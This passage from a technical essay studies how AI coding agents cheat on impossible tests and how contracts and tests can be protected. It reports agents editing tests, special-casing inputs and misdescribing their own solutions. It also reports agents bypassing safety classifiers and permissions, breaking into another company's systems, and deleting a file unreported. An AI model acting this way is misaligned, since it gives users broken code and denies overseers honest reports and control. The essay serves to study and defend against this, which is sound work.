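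They altered tests in two ways. A one-off change replaces one expected answer with a wrong one, while a conflicting change adds a second test that contradicts the first. They made both versions of 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that neither the developers' fix nor an empty patch could pass. The agents could read and edit the tests, but the prompt told them not to modify the tests and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

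GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test expected a wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the tasks with contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, o3 passed 49%, and all the models tested averaged 38%. Rates were far lower on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those in which one test expected a wrong answer.

The models passed in four ways: editing the tests, writing code that treats the tested inputs as special cases, redefining what counts as equal, and keeping hidden state so that the same call gives different answers. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

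Some of these passes are more harmful than others. In one run printed in the paper, Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed a wrong assertion back to the correct one. This broke the ban on editing tests, but the resulting test matched the task. Special-casing is worse because it leaves code in the product only to satisfy a bad test. Zhong and colleagues count both as cheating, so their headline cheating rates overstate how often the delivered program was wrong.

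The wording of the prompt made a big difference on the short problems. Zhong and colleagues compared four versions, all of which banned changes to the tests:

- The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests.
- The second dropped the demand to pass the tests.
- The third added that a correct program mattered more than passing flawed tests.
- The strictest told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape the code to pass.

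GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the contradictory problems with either of the first two prompts. The loosest prompt tells the models to follow the specification and pass every test, which is impossible on these problems. Removing the demand to pass barely lowered the rates, so that conflict can't explain them. The strictest prompt lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. None of the prompts significantly changed how well the models did on the original, solvable problems.

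On the larger SWE-bench tasks, the prompt's wording mattered much less. Replacing a loose prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

### Newer models

All of those models date from 2025. Developers report that their newer models do this less often, although few of the published figures cover altered tests. The closest comparison is in *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. On impossible coding problems, the model cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when instructed not to. Both rates were lower than for any earlier Claude model.

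By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses from internal use, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, or starting other agents with their permission checks turned off.

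That is compatible with Wynter's finding that Fable 5.1 removed the feature in 35% of runs when it worked alone. Nobody had explicitly told it to keep the feature, and a model can get better at obeying stated constraints without getting better at inferring unstated ones.

OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. The test followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation. It is therefore better evidence about agents that leave their assigned environment than about agents that edit a test inside it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that the absence of observed failures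 doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

Independent tests show that developers' models differ widely in how often they reward hack, which means scoring well through a loophole instead of doing the task. The AI security company Gray Swan published results in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The scenarios cover much more than passing tests. In one, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

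Some of the improvement may depend on the model recognising a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one of the few environments where Fable 5.2 cheated often, adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its benchmark scores will overstate how well it behaves in everyday work. peralice calls the results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work, and the added sentence was tested in only one environment.

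peralice also found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions, giving numbers that differed materially from those in its code. The false descriptions were convincing enough that peralice at first took the grader's correct verdicts for mistakes. An agent's own account of whether it kept a contract is therefore poor evidence, even when the agent rarely cheats.

### Proofs of almost nothing

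A contract can also be empty from the start without anyone being dishonest. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a "verified" program can fall short. The verifier may reject it, the proof may not be connected to a specification, or the specification may not match what the user wanted.

They measured the first two on a published method for generating verified Python by way of Dafny, which they reran with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of problems:

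| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten of the accepted programs had no postcondition. If `reserve_bulk` had none, Dafny would still prove that it terminates and never reads past the end of a list, but not that it reserves the right number of units. The example in the method's prompt had no postcondition either, and the model probably copied its form. Most of the programs were fine, and 92.6% of the attempts on HumanEval passed its ordinary tests, but the proof added very little to those tests.

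The last row is less alarming than it looks. Vempaty and colleagues count a postcondition as tied to the specification if it mentions a function or condition defined in a separate specification file. A postcondition written out in full beside the code, such as "the result is twice x", fails this test even if it is correct. The test also accepts a named condition that is always true. The second row is better evidence of empty proofs.

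For the third kind of failure, the paper uses its own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the system's fully verified programs failed hidden tests. These failures could come from a weak specification, a fault in the translation from Dafny, a time limit or a wrong test, and the paper doesn't separate these causes.

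Checking the contracts more directly gave a worse result. Of 1,316 programs that were verified and correct on the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) passed checks that included whether the precondition is right and whether the postcondition rejects wrong outputs. So even when the code and proof are good, the contract is often too poor to protect the code from the next edit.

### Keeping the contract out of reach

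The obvious defence is to stop the agent from writing to the contract and its tests. Zhong and colleagues tried two forms of this. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them without reducing normal performance. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but agents could still write special cases for the tests they could read. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks because they had lost the feedback they used to work out what to fix.

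A team can combine the two by letting the agent read the contract and run some of the tests, then judging the final version with tests the agent has never seen. Property-based tests suit this well because they can generate new requests for every run. The final check should use a copy of the contract and tests from outside the agent's workspace, so that the agent's changes to its own copy don't affect the result.

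The protected checks also have to cover the feature, so at least one hidden test should make a bulk request that fits and require it to succeed.

File permissions can protect the contract only if it has its own file. The shop's wrapper can go in a separate file, but in Dafny and Verus the clauses are in the function's header, directly above the code that the agent has to edit, so a program must compare the clauses before and after the edit and show any changes to a reviewer separately from the other edits.

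Separate review takes some of a person's time, but much less than reading the whole change. An edit of several hundred lines may alter only one clause, and a person who knows the shop can judge whether that clause should change. PDD Kit goes further and requires two people to approve the intent before any code exists. But reviewers will stop paying attention if they have to review every reworded clause.

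A language model can do a first pass at checking transcripts of agents' work for cheating, but it misses many cases. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models caught 86% to 89% of cases on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, an agent followed a wrong test and called the result "backward compatibility", and the Claude model checking the transcript accepted that explanation.

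Mutants, which are copies of the code with deliberate faults, can be used to check an edited contract without relying on anyone's explanation. If the new contract misses faults that the old one caught, the edit has weakened it. The drawback is that the verifier has to run again for every mutant.

### Allowing only additions

*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline that produces verified Dafny programs as training data for models, uses a rule that is stricter and easier to enforce. A model first writes the contract, the pipeline freezes it, and a model then writes the code and the proof. Freezing is meant to stop the model from making its own task easier. The researchers had seen a similar problem while the contracts were being drafted, when repeated error correction gradually weakened the postconditions.

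Freezing the specification completely turned out to be impractical. Even frontier models struggled to produce code for a specification with several functions without writing out the specification again. ATLAS therefore lets models rewrite it and then compares the two versions. Each function must keep its preconditions unchanged and retain all its original postconditions, but it may add new postconditions.

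Liskov and Wing's rule lets an edit weaken the precondition and strengthen the postcondition. If P and Q are the old precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the new ones, ATLAS requires

P′ = P and Q′ = Q ∧ R

where R stands for any added clauses. Every change that ATLAS accepts also satisfies Liskov and Wing, because the precondition stays the same and Q ∧ R implies Q.

ATLAS is less restrictive than it seems. An author who wants a stronger postcondition can always keep the old clauses and add the new ones, and the result means the same as the stronger postcondition alone. The only real restriction is that an author can't weaken a precondition. For instance, ATLAS would reject the harmless edit that lets `reserve` accept a quantity of zero.

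In return, a program can check the ATLAS rule by comparing clauses, without proving anything. Liskov and Wing's rule requires proving two implications, and a solver may fail to reach an answer on either one. Both rules stop an agent from adding a precondition that makes the faulty `reserve_bulk` look correct.

The comparison can still miss some changes. If a clause refers to a helper function, a change to the helper's definition can change the clause's meaning without changing its text. In Bakšys and colleagues' example, the helper has a postcondition that spells out its meaning, so the rule protects that too. A helper without one needs its whole definition frozen. The rule as stated also doesn't mention frame conditions, which list what a function may change. Liskov and Wing treat permission to change more objects as a weaker postcondition, so a team that borrows the ATLAS rule should also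 forbid additions to that list.

Added clauses also have a drawback. If an agent adds a postcondition that describes incidental behavior of the current code, such as the order in which it records the lots, callers may start to rely on that behavior, and later agents will have to preserve it.

### When the contract has to change

Some legitimate tasks break both rules, and the request to mark units as damaged can be one of them. Suppose the contract of `reserve` says it must return True whenever the quantity is at most total − reserved. With 10 units in total, 7 reserved and 2 damaged, a request for 2 must succeed under the old contract but fail under the new task. The correct edit therefore breaks a promise to existing callers, and adding postconditions can't avoid this.

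A contract can also be wrong. The list-counting function that Li and colleagues verified needed an extra precondition, a change that ATLAS would forbid, as would Liskov and Wing. A fixed contract suits a benchmark, where the contract is the problem to solve, but a team that maintains a product needs a way to change the contract.

An agent that finds such a conflict should leave the clause alone and send a request to somebody with the authority to change it. For the damaged units, it could look like this:

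```
clause:       reserve returns True if
              quantity <= total - reserved
conflict:     total 10, reserved 7, damaged 2, request for 2
              clause requires True, task requires False
replacement:  reserve returns True if
              quantity <= total - reserved - damaged
affects:      reserve_bulk, the stock report, two tests
status:       clause unchanged, check still failing
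```

The second entry matters most because it lets the shop's manager decide, without reading a formula, whether to sell a damaged unit. The list of affected code needs checking, since agents often miss places that depend on what they change. The failing check keeps the edit out of the product until someone approves the request. The approved clause can then go in as a separate change, and the agent's code has to pass the new version like any other edit.

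Requests that only add postconditions could skip most of this, with an occasional review of the accumulated additions. A request to remove a postcondition, add a precondition or let a function modify more state should always go to a person.

Agents also need a way to stop that ends the run. In ImpossibleBench's main experiment, the strict prompt included an instruction to stop on finding a flawed test, but the surrounding loop rejected each failed submission and prompted the model for another. ImpossibleBench also tested an option to flag the task for a person, which ended the run. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. It reduced success on the original tasks only slightly, so the models rarely used it on tasks they could have solved.

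The main drawback of raising a conflict is the wait. An agent that raises one at midnight may get no answer until morning, and people run agents in unattended loops to avoid such interruptions. Meanwhile, the agent can work on parts of the task that don't depend on the disputed clause. In the shop, it could build the screen for marking damaged units while it waits for the manager's decision on `reserve`.
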